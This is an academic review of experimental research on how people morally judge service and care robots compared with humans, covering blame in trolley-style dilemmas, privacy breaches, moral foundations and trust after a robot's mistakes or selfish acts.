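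People who raise ethical concerns about robots may still want to use them. In *Are we ready for robots that care for us?*, Pino, Boulay and colleagues (2015) found that people who were ready to adopt a robot discussed ethical issues more than people who saw no use for one. This makes sense because people have more reason to think about the risks of something they might bring into their homes. A designer who treated every concern as a rejection would misunderstand some of the most interested customers.

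A worry that doesn't predict use may still be important. Etemad-Sajadi and colleagues measured intentions, and McLeay and colleagues measured opinions of an imaginary firm, but neither team observed how people behaved when they met a robot. Even stated worries about privacy are weaker evidence than experiments in which people see a robot violate someone's privacy.

### Conduct, design and the firm's decision

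People's concerns can be about what the robot does, how its maker designed it, or how a firm decided to use it. A single theme, such as privacy, can include all three. A hotel guest may object that a robot repeated something she said in her room, that it has a microphone she can't switch off, or that the hotel sells the recordings.

Some concerns are about the robot's conduct, such as misleading a customer, treating some guests worse than others or failing to help someone in danger. Others are mostly about its design, such as problems with accents, weak security and a cuddly appearance that might humiliate an older person. The firm decides whether to replace staff, whether to tell guests about the robot, whether guests can choose a person instead, and who will help when the robot breaks down. Firms also set prices, which put Paro out of reach for many families, though governments could subsidise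 the robots.

A robot that reasons about ethics could address only some of these concerns. It might recognise the frightened customer's request for help even if nobody had programmed the code word, or stop recording when a guest starts to discuss her health. But it couldn't do much about job losses, because it would still replace the receptionist. Many of Lin's participants who complained that robots were inflexible wanted a person to take over, and better moral reasoning would satisfy them only if they trusted the robot to use it.

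Customers' answers most strongly support the case for responsible firms, because at least five of the sixteen issues in Lin's study depend mainly on the hotel: telling guests about robots, offering them a choice, correcting mistakes, not misusing their data and not replacing staff. Safety engineering deals with few of these, so users need a responsible firm as well as a safe product. Consumer law can require a shop to be honest about its pans, but it doesn't stop the shop from replacing its assistants with robots. A retailer that took its customers' concerns seriously would have to consider its staff as well as its sales policy.

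People's moral expectations are difficult for designers to meet because many of them are not about the robot. Malle and Scheutz's five abilities could help a robot treat a guest fairly or explain a mistake, but they wouldn't give the guest the choice of a human receptionist. Etemad-Sajadi and colleagues also found that people who saw robots as social actors and wanted them to be more humanlike were keener to use them. A firm might therefore attract more users by giving its robot better manners, without addressing their worries about jobs and data.

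People also can't report concerns about things they don't know about. One of Lin's participants said they had no idea how a hotel chatbot chose the restaurants and activities it recommended. A guest who has never considered that the hotel might earn a commission on some of those recommendations wouldn't mention it in an interview.

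## Whether people hold robots to human standards

Researchers such as Lin use interviews and questionnaires to find out what people want from robots, but they rarely ask what the same people would want from a human in the same job. The comparison would help designers decide whether to model a robot's behaviour on a good employee's. A cookware shop could write down how its most honest assistant treats customers and have a robot do the same, but the robot might still offend customers if they hold robots to different standards.

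People might want a robot to choose differently from a human, blame it more or less than a human for the same choice, or object to it making the choice at all. Experiments have found some of these differences, but usually in scenarios about trains, lifeboats and hospital beds rather than shopping.

### A runaway train in a coal mine

The best-known evidence comes from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. Diverting it is the utilitarian choice, and refusing is the deontological one. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments in which 316 people judged either a human or a robot facing a version of this dilemma. Participants expected the robot more strongly than the human to sacrifice the one person, and blamed it more than the human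 if it did not. They generally thought it permissible for a human to make the sacrifice, but blamed a human more for making it than for doing nothing.

A year later, Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, tested whether the robot's looks matter. In their story, a repairman, a repair robot or an AI with no body notices four miners trapped in a train without brakes. The train will hit a wall and kill them unless the repairer switches it to a side rail, where it will kill a lone miner whose headset keeps him from hearing it. Drawings showed the robot as either mechanical or humanlike, but the text describing it did not change. Participants then used a slider, apparently from 0 to 100, to rate how much blame the repairer deserved.

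The first experiment had 633 participants, and the third had 423 and a slightly different way of stopping the train. These were the average blame scores for the human and the robot:

| Experiment | Agent | Blame for acting | Blame for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, neutral wording | Human | 47.9 | 27.8 |
| | Mechanical robot | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Third, with a picture | Human | 49.9 | 32.2 |
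| | Mechanical robot | 33.6 | 38.7 |
| Third, text only | Human | 53.0 | 22.3 |
| | Robot | 26.4 | 26.4 |

The human got 16 to 27 points more blame than the robot for making the sacrifice, while the robot got only about 4 to 7 points more than the human for doing nothing. This suggests mainly that people are more lenient towards a robot that makes the sacrifice, which is a more modest conclusion than the one researchers often draw, that people want robots to be utilitarian.

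The effect is also fragile. It vanished in the first experiment when the story described directing the train "toward the single miner". It did not appear in the second experiment, the largest of the three, whose 941 participants blamed every kind of agent more for acting. In the third, the usual two-sided test gives about p = 0.06 for the text-only result and 0.08 for the picture result, both just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Malle and Scheutz call the effect relatively small. Even in the first experiment, where it was clearest, it accounts for only about 2% of the variation in blame that other factors leave unexplained.

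### Results for machines, intentions for people

César Hidalgo and colleagues ran more than 80 randomised experiments, covering a wide range of situations, for their book *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021). They concluded that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. In *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022) sought to explain this difference through two qualities that people ascribe to minds: *agency*, the ability to plan and act, and *experience*, the ability to feel.

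They analysed answers from 625 British adults who read about Alice, described as a human or as one of four machines. A few words in the description gave each machine high or low agency and high or low experience. Alice then got into trouble in nine scenarios. For example, she dug through a grave that she hadn't noticed, gave women smaller pay rises than men, injured a pedestrian while swerving to avoid a falling tree, and cleaned a bathroom floor with an old national flag. Participants rated how wrong, how harmful and how intentional each act was, and Zhang and colleagues fitted an equation to the ratings:

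wrongness = a + b × harm + c × intention + d × harm × intention

All three ratings run from 0 to 1. The last two columns of this table show how wrong the fitted equations predict a seriously harmful act (0.8) would seem if it were a pure accident or fully intended.

| Alice is | a | b | c | d | Accident | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human | 0.161 | 0.204 | 0.372 | 0.226 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
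| Any of the machines | 0.199 | 0.334 | 0.216 | 0.158 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| A high-agency machine | 0.198 | 0.215 | 0.222 | 0.310 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| A low-agency machine | 0.198 | 0.380 | 0.222 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

Suppose a shop robot accidentally knocks a hot pan off a display and burns a customer. On these figures, people would judge this clearly worse than the same accident caused by a human assistant. If the act were deliberate, they would judge it slightly worse when the human did it.

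Describing a machine as having more agency led people to judge it more as they would a human, and cut the overall distance between the two equations by more than half. Describing it as having more experience made no reliable difference. To check that the descriptions had worked, Zhang and colleagues asked about Alice's agency, including whether she could tell right from wrong, so their measure of agency overlaps with perceived robot morality. A customer who thinks a robot knows right from wrong may therefore be more likely to forgive its accidents and to resent what it does on purpose.

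In the equations, harm and intention explained about half of the variation in judgments of the human Alice, but only 27% of the variation in judgments of the machines. People seem to have had less settled ideas about what makes a machine's act wrong, or to have relied on something that wasn't in the questionnaire.

### Lifeguards, nurses and doctors

The trolley problem is a flawed test of utilitarian expectations because the utilitarian choice is always to act and the deontological choice is always to do nothing. People may simply dislike a robot that stands idle in an emergency, because they wonder what it is there for. Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues removed this problem in *Innocence over utilitarianism* with a story in which a lifeguard has to act either way. Two drunken motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat, all three men end up in the sea, and the boats drift apart. The lifeguard,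 who is a human or a robot, can reach either the two drunks or the fisherman.

Across eight experiments with 3,752 people in total, and a web survey of about 19,000, participants preferred that the robot save one innocent fisherman rather than two culpable men, although a utilitarian would normally save the two. In the first experiment, they judged the robot more negatively for saving the two men, but did not judge the human more negatively for the same choice. When everyone in the water was equally innocent or equally to blame, people wanted the robot to save the larger number.

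Sundvall and colleagues conclude that people expect robots to follow whichever norm stands out in the situation, and to follow it more strictly than humans. The gap between robot and human was widest when the lifeguard broke that norm. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that people want robots to consider only how many lives are saved.

An overlapping group of researchers, also led from Finland, studied medical decisions in *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues). An anthropologist first interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, average age 80, who worried mainly about autonomy and trust. In four experiments, 2,150 participants then judged cases in which a doctor ordered a human or robot nurse to medicate an unwilling patient by force. Participants preferred nurses of either kind who respected the patient's wishes, and they found the use of force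 less acceptable from a robot than from a human.

This gap persisted whether the story described the nurse as competent or incompetent, whether the patient lived or died, and whether or not the nurse's superiors were also machines. When the robot refused to use force, people judged it at least as favourably as a human who refused, so they were not rating the robot lower just for being a robot.

Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues also found a similar pattern in judgments of end-of-life decisions. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* reports eight experiments, mostly about unconscious patients, with 5,837 participants. People approved less when an AI doctor withdrew life support than when a human doctor did, even if the AI only recommended it. The gap disappeared when the doctor kept life support on. It also disappeared when the patient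 demanded a lethal injection or the removal of a respirator and the doctor complied.

This was partly because people thought the AI was less competent and less able to explain itself. In the nursing study, by contrast, describing the robot as competent did not remove the gap. A patient's refusal may matter so much that skill makes little difference, whereas the decision about an unconscious patient depends on a prognosis that the doctor could get wrong.

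### Evidence that the standards are nearly the same

In six surveys about care robots, however, researchers found little evidence that people hold robots and human caregivers to different standards. They ran the surveys partly in Cincinnati and partly in Hamburg, using different samples and methods, and asked people what would be acceptable and ethical for each kind of caregiver. They concluded that designers can base a robot's norms on those that already govern how people treat each other.

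That conclusion leaves anyone who claims a difference to prove it. But failing to find a gap is weak evidence that people judge robots and humans equally, unless the surveys could have detected a gap large enough to matter. A later project is more helpful because it examined the size of the gap. It repeated part of the earlier work in two online experiments and reanalysed the data from Hidalgo and colleagues' book. People tended to rate a robot's actions as slightly less ethical than a human's, but the differences were small and varied between scenarios.

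The same data have therefore supported both sides. The two readings are compatible, because one concerns how wrong people think an act is and the other concerns how they reach that view. Under Zhang and colleagues' equations, people judge machines more harshly than humans for accidents and less harshly for intended harm. The average difference across both kinds of act could be close to zero even if people judged machines and humans differently for most acts.

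Small average differences in how people judge robots and humans should reassure designers about routine tasks, such as reminding a resident to drink or helping her out of a chair. They are weaker evidence about the rare act where the gap might be large.

### Shops, households and offices

Few of these experiments involve a purchase. Stock-Homburg and Heitlinger (2022), in *Good Robot, Bad Robot*, compared customers' reactions to service robots and human staff who either followed norms or broke them. Customers marked human staff down more than robots for breaking norms, and up more for following them. They also felt more anger and frustration towards human staff when the service failed.

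People often condemn a misbehaving member of their own group more than an outsider who does the same thing, because the insider lets the group down. Psychologists call this the "black sheep effect". Stock-Homburg and Heitlinger found that customers put human staff in their own group and robots outside it, regardless of the type of service or how often they dealt with the robots. A robot's rudeness therefore seems more like a mechanical fault than bad behaviour by one of their own.

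If this holds for the customer with the small hob, she will resent a shop assistant more than a robot for talking her into the expensive pan. She will also give the robot less credit for honest advice. A retailer that cares only about its customers' reactions would then have less to lose from a robot's dishonesty than from an employee's, and less to gain from its honesty. In the lifeguard study, by contrast, people were stricter with the robot for breaking a norm.

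Home robots raise smaller dilemmas than lifeguards do. In *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots*, Wächter and Lindner (2018) had 30 students talk to Immanuel, a humanoid robot head that the experimenter secretly operated from behind them (the Wizard of Oz method). Immanuel described four dilemmas that its robot "colleagues" had faced, including the one in the coal mine, and asked what they should have done. After learning what each colleague did, the students rated its blame on an 11-point scale, scored here from 0 to 100.

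| What the utilitarian robot would do | Students who wanted this, out of 30 | Median blame for doing it | Median blame for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a man with a weak heart to exercise by falsely saying that the robot faces the junkyard if he doesn't | 16 | 35 | 10 |
| Let a ten-year-old watch a film that the parent has forbidden | 2 | 80 | 0 |
| Give an orphanage €10 that a cashier handed over by mistake and will have to repay | 3 | 70 | 0 |
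| Sacrifice one miner to save four | 24 | 30 | 50 |

The medians add up to 215 units of blame for the utilitarian robot. A deontological robot that never lied, disobeyed the parent, kept the money or caused harm would receive only 60. Wächter and Lindner conclude that companion robots might do better with rules or values than with utilitarian calculation.

The result depends heavily on what counts as utilitarian, because the students disliked a crude version that considers only the next hour. A utilitarian robot could return the €10, since the cashier may need it as much as the orphanage does, and Wächter and Lindner acknowledge that a utilitarian might be indifferent. A robot that returned the money would score 145. If it also considered what happens to a family when the babysitter ignores the parent's rules, it might forbid the film, which would lower its total to 65, almost the same as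 the deontological robot's.

The experiment didn't compare robots with humans, so it can't show that people hold robots to a different standard. But the students gave reasons that people would also give about a human helper. They said that keeping the money would harm the cashier, that everyone makes mistakes, and that a babysitter should follow the parent's instructions. None of them mentioned making the child as happy as possible. In everyday cases like these, they wanted the robot to do roughly what a decent babysitter or shopper would.

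In *Moral Machines*, Kegel examines when people think a robot meant to do something. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe described a company chairman who starts a profitable programme and says he doesn't care about its effect on the environment. The story had two versions, which differed only in that effect. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of people said the chairman had harmed it intentionally. When the programme helped the environment, only 23% said he had helped it intentionally.

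Kegel tested this *Knobe effect* with a robot in an office and found that whether a side effect is morally good or bad also changes how far people think the robot intended it. The shop robot's software is designed to make a profit, and the customer wastes money as a side effect of its advice. She may say that the robot meant to cheat her, even though nobody gave it that goal.

The Knobe effect also complicates the finding that people judge humans by intention and machines by harm. If people infer intention partly from how bad the result is, their ratings of intention and harm are not independent, and an equation can't cleanly separate the influence of each on judgments of wrongness.

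### Which explanations survive

The stakes can't fully explain when people hold robots to different standards from humans. The results for trains and lifeguards, and the milder ones for care tasks, fit the idea that people apply special standards to robots only when lives are at stake. But there was no gap in several life-and-death cases, including one where a doctor gave a lethal injection at the patient's request, and Hidalgo's group found differences in cases involving plagiarised song lyrics and a flag on a bathroom floor.

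In the medical studies, consent better explains the difference in how people judged robots and humans. People objected more to the machine than to a human when it forced medicine on an unwilling patient or ended the life of one who could not say what she wanted, but not when the patient had asked for the act. Consent doesn't explain the coal mine result, though, because people judged the robot less harshly there even though the lone miner never agreed to die.

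The questions researchers ask better explain why some studies find a difference between robots and humans and others don't. A judgment of wrongness is mostly about the act, whereas blame is about whoever did it. In all three experiments by Malle and Scheutz, people judged the wrongness of the human's and the robot's decisions similarly and differed only in how they blamed the two. In the first, 17% of participants said that a machine can't be judged morally wrong, and 36% said that it can't be blamed. The care surveys found little difference, which fits this explanation because they asked what was acceptable.

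This explanation has exceptions too. In the lifeguard and nursing studies, participants judged the decision and gaps still appeared. People may also object to machines making moral decisions at all because, as Bigman (2018) points out, they often think morality requires a full human mind, able to think and feel. Someone can hold this view and still think that the machine decided correctly. Similarly, if a child had to choose which relative to save from a fire, people would say the child should never have faced the choice, whatever they thought of the answer.

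The evidence on robots' appearance is thin, and designers can't count on a humanlike face to make customers apply human standards. Malle and Scheutz found that people judged the humanlike robot much as they judged the human, and only the mechanical robot differently. But a direct comparison of the two robots in the first experiment was not significant (p = 0.11). People also judged the AI much like the human, although it had no body. If a human shape led people to apply human standards, they should have judged the AI least like the human. Sundvall and colleagues cite another experiment in which people judged decisions by robots with humanlike faces as less moral than the same decisions by either humans or plainer robots.

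Perceived agency has better support, since Zhang and colleagues varied it directly and people's judgments changed as predicted. It might also explain some effects of appearance, if a humanlike body made people assume a more capable mind. The only relevant check was in the third coal-mine experiment, where the pictures didn't affect how much agency or experience people ascribed to robots. However, the questions were about robots in general, not the one in the story.

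Finally, people may judge humans by roles that they don't think robots really have. In *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017), a military decision-maker had to choose whether to carry out a lethal strike. People were less likely to see an artificial agent as part of a social structure, and they explained and justified its actions differently. According to Sundvall and colleagues' summary of this research, people blamed a human pilot more for disobeying the order to strike than for obeying it, but blamed an AI equally for both. This may be because the pilot has a commander and comrades to let down. The black sheep effect rests on a similar idea, that only a member of a group can betray it.

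A robot's role seems the most promising explanation for how people judge it in shops, because a shop assistant's duties come from the job, and a robot can hold that job without otherwise belonging to the staff. Role doesn't fully explain judgments in hospitals, where replacing the nurse's human superiors with machines completely changed the social structure but barely changed people's judgments.

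### What designers can copy

On this evidence, designers can model a robot's duties on the ordinary duties of a good employee. People want a robot to return money that isn't its own, follow a parent's instructions and respect a patient's refusal, as they would want a person to. No experiment reviewed here suggests that customers would prefer a shop robot to lie to them for the greater good. Even if they are more lenient with a robot that lies than with a person who does, they are reacting differently to a breach of the same norm.

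Copying a good employee's discretion is riskier. Experienced nurses sometimes override a patient, and people tolerate this less from a robot. In a care home, a human carer might lock the front door when a confused resident wants to go out at night, and most families would be grateful. The nursing results suggest families might be less comfortable if a robot did it. A designer who trained a robot on all the carer's good decisions would also teach it to lock the door.

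People are likely to judge a robot's accident more by the damage than they would a human's, so a shop can't expect lack of intent to excuse a robot as much as it would a trainee. The robot may have to be more careful than a human around hot pans, or stay away from them.

Public opinion doesn't settle which decisions a robot ought to make. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler (2025) argues that artificial agents lack consciousness, so they differ from humans in moral status and emotion, and that this affects relationships and responsibility. Semler thinks these differences are grounds for requiring humans to make certain decisions. For example, a family might be content for a robot to decide that their father should stop driving, and might judge its decision as they would a doctor's. On Semler's view, it could still matter to the father to have the decision made by someone who could understand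 what he was losing and take responsibility for it.

### A study that would settle it

A decisive experiment would vary together the factors that existing studies have mostly varied one at a time. Participants would watch a human, a humanlike robot or a plain machine do and say the same thing. The cases would range from giving honest advice about a pan to preventing someone from leaving a building, and would include some that end in death. In half the cases of each kind the agent would act, and in the other half it would let something happen. The person affected would have agreed, objected or been unable to say.

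Every participant would say what the agent should do, whether what it did was acceptable, how much blame it and its employer deserve, and whether it should have been making the decision at all. From these separate answers, researchers could tell whether people disagree about the act, the agent or the employer. They would also need dozens of scenarios, since a result from one coal mine scenario may not apply to other situations.

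The sample would have to be much larger than usual. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of a fifth of a standard deviation between judgments of a robot and of a human, an experiment needs almost 400 people judging each. To have the same chance of detecting a change of that size in the robot-human gap from everyday to lethal cases, it needs almost 800 people in each of four groups. The first coal-mine experiment had about 20 people for each combination of conditions. Researchers would also have to decide in advance how small a gap they would count as no gap, so that the experiment could provide evidence of equal standards rather than merely fail to find a difference.

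Most participants so far have been students or online survey respondents. The new study should recruit shop customers and care home residents, and part of it should use a real robot and a real member of staff following the same script. Someone who calmly rates how much a repair robot in a story is to blame may feel differently about a robot that has just refused to let her leave.

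## How customers respond when a robot behaves well or badly

People can think a robot acted wrongly and keep using it, just as they can expect robots to take jobs and still ask one for directions. A firm deciding how much to spend on making its robots behave well therefore needs to know whether bad behaviour lowers customers' opinion of the robot, damages their trust or changes what they do. Experiments have mostly measured opinion and trust rather than customers' behaviour.

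### A robot that heard what the manager said

The most complete experiment is about privacy, meaning control over information about oneself. Söderlund (2023), in *Service robots and artificial morality*, showed people a video of a man in an office talking to Alex, a small humanoid robot with a synthetic voice. Alex appears to act by itself but follows a script. It tells the man that it stores what people in the office say in the cloud, and when he tests it, it repeats what he yelled last week about the new copying machine. The man then says he gave the manager, Stephen, a project proposal a week ago and has heard nothing. He asks what Stephen has said about it.

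The video had three endings. In one, Alex refuses, says that telling the man would not be right, and sends him to Stephen. In another, Alex reports that Stephen called the proposal unrealistic and the man a low performer with poor leadership skills. In the third, Alex reports that Stephen praised both the proposal and the man. Söderlund included the praise to check whether people mind the disclosure itself or only the bad news.

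Söderlund assigned members of an online panel to the endings at random and analysed 347 sets of answers. These are the average ratings, on scales from 1 to 10:

| Ending | Respect for privacy | Overall evaluation of the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Alex refuses | 8.09 | 6.68 |
| Alex repeats criticism | 2.51 | 5.27 |
| Alex repeats praise | 2.81 | 5.59 |

Participants clearly saw the disclosure as a breach of privacy, and it made no significant difference whether Alex passed on praise or criticism. The disclosure lowered ratings of the robot's respect for privacy by more than five points, but lowered its overall evaluation by only 1.1 to 1.4 points. The middle of the scale is 5.5, so participants rated a robot that leaked its manager's private remarks as mediocre rather than bad.

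One reason may be that the participants had nothing at stake. Söderlund expects stronger reactions from people whose own privacy a robot has violated, and points out that most managers probably assume their remarks about staff will spread. However, the man in the video received the information he asked for. A user who benefits from a leak might like the robot more, but the experiment didn't test this.

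The refusing robot also used moral language, while the other two just answered the question. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore come from what Alex said about its decision rather than from keeping the secret. Söderlund suggests comparing refusals with and without reasons, which would help to separate the two effects.

There was also no neutral ending, such as one in which Alex hadn't heard Stephen say anything. Without one, we can't tell whether refusing raised people's opinion of the robot or leaking lowered it. A retailer would want to know whether good conduct earns customers' approval or only avoids their disapproval.

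Participants gave the robot a score of 8.09 even though it records the whole office and keeps the recordings in the cloud. They seem to have judged its respect for privacy mainly by the one request they saw it refuse.

### Measuring perceived morality

Söderlund measured perceived robot morality by asking how far people agreed that the robot could understand the good and bad consequences of its behaviour, could distinguish good from bad, understood what could harm people, and seemed to have a sense of what is fair. The robot that refused to disclose Stephen's remarks scored 6.54 out of 10, and the two that disclosed them scored significantly lower.

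These statements are mostly about what the robot can understand, but participants inferred its understanding from its conduct. They apparently took the leak as a sign that Alex understood less. This inference often fails with people. An office gossip usually knows that the remarks were private, which is partly why colleagues resent him. If customers reason as the participants did, a woman who catches the shop robot pushing the expensive pan may decide that it is stupid rather than dishonest. She would then have less reason to resent the robot, and perhaps more reason to complain to the shop.

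Other questionnaires draw finer distinctions. The Perceived Moral Agency Scale has separate questions about whether a robot has a sense of right and wrong and whether it depends on its programming, so people can answer yes to both. The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, which Malle developed with Daniel Ullman, separates trust in a robot's reliability and ability from trust in its ethics and sincerity. The second distinction is useful in a shop, where a robot may know the products well and still recommend the wrong one.

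### What the mediation analysis can show about cause

Söderlund's explanation for the lower evaluations is a chain. Disclosing the remarks makes the robot seem less moral, a robot that seems less moral also seems less human, and people like a robot less when it seems less human. *Mediation analysis* estimates how much of an effect passes through intermediate steps like these, by estimating each link and multiplying the results:

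−1.41 × 0.50 × 0.48 ≈ −0.34

The first number is the effect of disclosure on perceived morality, apparently in standard deviations. The second is how much higher people rated the robot's humanness for each extra unit of perceived morality, and the third is how much higher they rated the robot overall for each extra unit of humanness. Multiplying the three gives the *indirect effect*, −0.34. The *direct effect*, which did not pass through this chain, was −0.44. The total effect was −0.78, so the chain accounts for less than half of it even if every link is causal.

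Some of these links have better support than others. Each person saw a randomly assigned ending, so the difference in perceived morality between the groups is good evidence that disclosure lowered it. But how moral or human people found the robot was not randomly assigned, so the 0.50 and 0.48 describe only associations between their answers, and several other explanations would fit them. For example, a viewer who disliked the leaking robot may have rated it lower on everything, including how human it was. Or the robot may have seemed less moral because it seemed less human.

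Söderlund acknowledges the second possibility and suggests that the influence may run both ways. A face and a voice may make it easier to see a mind in the robot, and signs of morality may then make it seem even more human. The analysis showed that the indirect effect was very unlikely to be zero, but it didn't establish the order of the steps.

*Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI* (Banks, 2024) reports that when people first encountered a humanoid robot that had done nothing morally good or bad, their judgments of its mind, morality and trustworthiness arose together, in no particular order. This looks more like a single general impression than a chain in which one judgment leads to the next. The pattern became unstable when people met a robot in person, so perhaps neither explanation applies at a shop counter.

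In Söderlund's model, perceived morality also affects the evaluation only through perceived humanness. But people may prefer a robot that knows right from wrong however human it seems, and some of that preference would then be included in the direct effect. A firm that relied on this model might try to make up for a robot's bad conduct by giving it a more humanlike face, which would do little good if customers cared about the conduct itself. People may also warm to a robot that shares their view of what is right. *Extending the Moral Template for Service Robots* (Soderlund, 2026) takes up that idea for robots that judge people.

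To test the chain properly, researchers would have to vary perceived morality separately from the robot's behaviour. They might tell half the viewers beforehand that Alex can recognise confidential information, tell the other half that it can't, and then show everyone the same leak. If Söderlund is right, the first group should find Alex more human and like it more. But they might like it less, because they would think it had recognised the information as confidential and shared it anyway.

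Söderlund also takes the results as evidence that people react to humanlike robots much as they react to people. The experiment can't establish this, because every participant watched a robot. A human colleague who passed on the same remarks might have lost more of the participants' goodwill, given the "black sheep" effect that Stock-Homburg and Heitlinger found.

### Good and bad conduct of other kinds

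Privacy is only one of the norms a service robot can break. *Moral foundations theory*, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham developed with others, holds that people have several distinct kinds of moral intuition. It began with five and has since gained liberty as a candidate. These invented examples apply them to the cookware shop:

| Foundation | How a shop robot might violate it |
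|---|---|
| Care | Lets a man with shaky hands buy a heavy pan |
| Fairness | Quotes higher prices to customers in expensive coats |
| Loyalty | Mocks the shop's own staff in front of customers |
| Authority | Ignores the manager's order to stop a demonstration |
| Purity | Stirs the sample soup after picking up rubbish |
| Liberty | Blocks a customer's way until she has heard about an offer |

Moral foundations theory is useful to researchers because it stops them from treating one kind of wrong as all of morality. It is less helpful when foundations conflict. For example, a robot that tells a customer she can buy the same pan for less across the road is being honest with her but disloyal to the shop.

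*Customer Responses to (Im)Moral Behavior of Service Robots* (2023) reports four online experiments, which also form part of Kegel's dissertation. They used the theory to define moral and immoral behaviour for a service robot and to write a vignette about that behaviour in a shop. The robots were a humanoid and an android, a robot built to look like a real person. The robot's behaviour significantly affected customers' trust in it and their ethical concerns about it.

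This setting is closer to the case of the pans than Söderlund's office is, and the result shows that a robot's conduct can also affect trust. That gives a retailer a reason to take its robot's conduct seriously. But even a small effect can be statistically significant, so the result doesn't show how many customers the retailer would lose by neglecting that conduct.

Other researchers examined the foundations one at a time. They had 402 American adults watch videos of "Ray", who was either a life-size robot or a young woman, answering six moral dilemmas and one question with no moral content. Each participant saw Ray either uphold every norm or violate every norm. Those who saw violations rated Ray's answers as worse for all six foundations, and it made little difference whether Ray was a robot or a woman. The worse participants thought Ray's answers were, the less moral and trustworthy they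 generally found Ray.

In a laboratory version, 92 people read the dilemmas aloud to Ray from about eight feet away. The results were similar except for loyalty, where good and bad answers got much the same ratings. This may be because nearly half the participants thought the loyalty dilemma was about a different moral foundation. For fairness, people reacted more strongly to the robot than to the woman. On a seven-point scale, they gave the robot 6.3 for upholding fairness and 2.1 for violating it, compared with 4.9 and 4.4 for the woman.

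This evidence is too weak to show that customers care more about fairness in robots than in staff. The fairness dilemma touched on people losing their jobs, and a robot's opinion on that subject is bound to sound different from a person's. The groups were also small, and the researchers didn't assign people to the robot or the woman at random. The robot was too big to keep moving, so it took the earlier sessions and the woman took the later ones.

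The laboratory study also found that people tended to trust the woman more when they thought she had answered well and was responsible for her answers. With the robot, one pattern of higher trust combined good answers with low perceived responsibility. People may have assumed that somebody else deserved the credit. If so, a shop whose robot gives honest advice might get some of the credit, but only if customers see the robot as part of the shop.

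In both studies, Ray only said what it would do, and nobody saw it act. People's ratings of Ray therefore show how they respond to the morals a robot claims to have. Customers might change their minds if they later saw Ray act differently.

### Dishonesty and incompetence at the same price

A customer who buys the wrong pan on a robot's advice loses the same amount of money whether the robot misread the label or recommended the pan to increase the shop's profits. If she reacts differently in the two cases, she is responding to more than her loss. Söderlund's experiment can't isolate that additional response because Alex either kept the secret or leaked it, and never leaked it by mistake.

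Khavas, Perkins and colleagues (2021), in *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot*, designed a computer game that can. A person and a robot search an area for hidden targets over 10 to 15 rounds. There are three kinds of target:

| Target | Effect on the team's score | Effect on the collector's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Gold star | +100 | 0 |
| Red circle | −100 | 0 |
| Pink triangle | −100 | +100 |

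The player can't watch the robot search, and learns what it collected only after deciding whether to add its score for that round to the team's or discard it. In certain rounds, one version of the robot picks red circles, which looks incompetent, and another picks pink triangles, which looks selfish. The team loses the same number of points either way, so a player who cared only about the team's score would have no reason to trust one robot less than the other.

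Khavas and colleagues had reason to expect people to respond differently to a robot's mistakes and its dishonesty. Research on how people judge each other has found that observers learn more about someone's competence from a good performance than from a bad one, because even skilled people make mistakes. They learn more about integrity from bad behaviour, because dishonest people are honest most of the time, so one theft reveals more than a week without stealing. If customers judge robots the same way, a shop robot could recover from a mistake by being right the next few times, but recovering from a lie would be much harder.

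Trivedi, Khavas and Robinette (2022) had about 100 people play the game online. In *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment*, they report preliminary results in which the moral violation had a significant effect on trust. These results do not yet show whether selfishness reduces trust in a robot more than an equally damaging mistake does, which is the comparison the game was designed to make. They planned a more realistic version for about 100 people in person, set in an office where the robot might pick up a fire extinguisher, a fire or a "life potion".

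The game has an advantage over questionnaires because players make a decision, to accept or discard the robot's score, instead of giving an opinion. But online players received $4 for taking part, so the decision may have affected only their points. It is also unclear why a robot would want points. Players may have found the selfish robot more odd than immoral, whereas a shopper can easily see who gains when a robot sells her an expensive pan.

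### Moral robots and efficient ones

Good conduct can take time in a shop. A robot that asks about a customer's hob, how much she can lift and what she already owns will serve fewer people in an hour than one that points to a shelf. Customers who approve of honest, careful robots in a questionnaire may still prefer the faster one when there is a queue.

Kegel studied this trade-off through field experiments in retail and personal services, followed by interviews with customers. Whether customers preferred a moral robot or an efficient one was linked to *product involvement*, or how much the product matters to the buyer. A wedding present, for example, matters more to most people than a washing-up sponge.

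Greater involvement in a purchase could make a particular customer value a scrupulous robot more or less. Someone choosing a pan that she will use every day for twenty years has more to lose from bad advice, so she has more reason to want a scrupulous robot. But she may also have read all the reviews and know which pan she wants, so the robot's careful questions would only delay her. A retailer would have to find out which kind of customer it mostly has, or let the robot ask each customer whether she wants advice.

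Customers' preferences are a better guide to how much time a robot should spend with them than to whether it should be honest. Asking three questions lengthens the conversation, but quoting the true price instead of a false one does not. If customers in a hurry prefer the efficient robot, the shop has a good reason to shorten the conversation, but not to factor profits into the ranking again.

Kegel also ran a laboratory study with vignettes to find out why customers respond as they do. It drew on *expectancy–disconfirmation* theory, in which satisfaction depends on how a service compares with what people expected. Measuring this by subtracting the expected score from the perceived one treats very different experiences as equal. Someone who expected a robot to score 2 out of 7 for morality and gave it 3 gets the same result, +1, as someone who expected 6 and gave it 7.

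Kegel used polynomial regression, which keeps the two scores separate. If E is the morality a customer expects and P is the morality she perceives, both measured from the middle of the scale, the usual equation is:

response = b₀ + b₁E + b₂P + b₃E² + b₄EP + b₅P²

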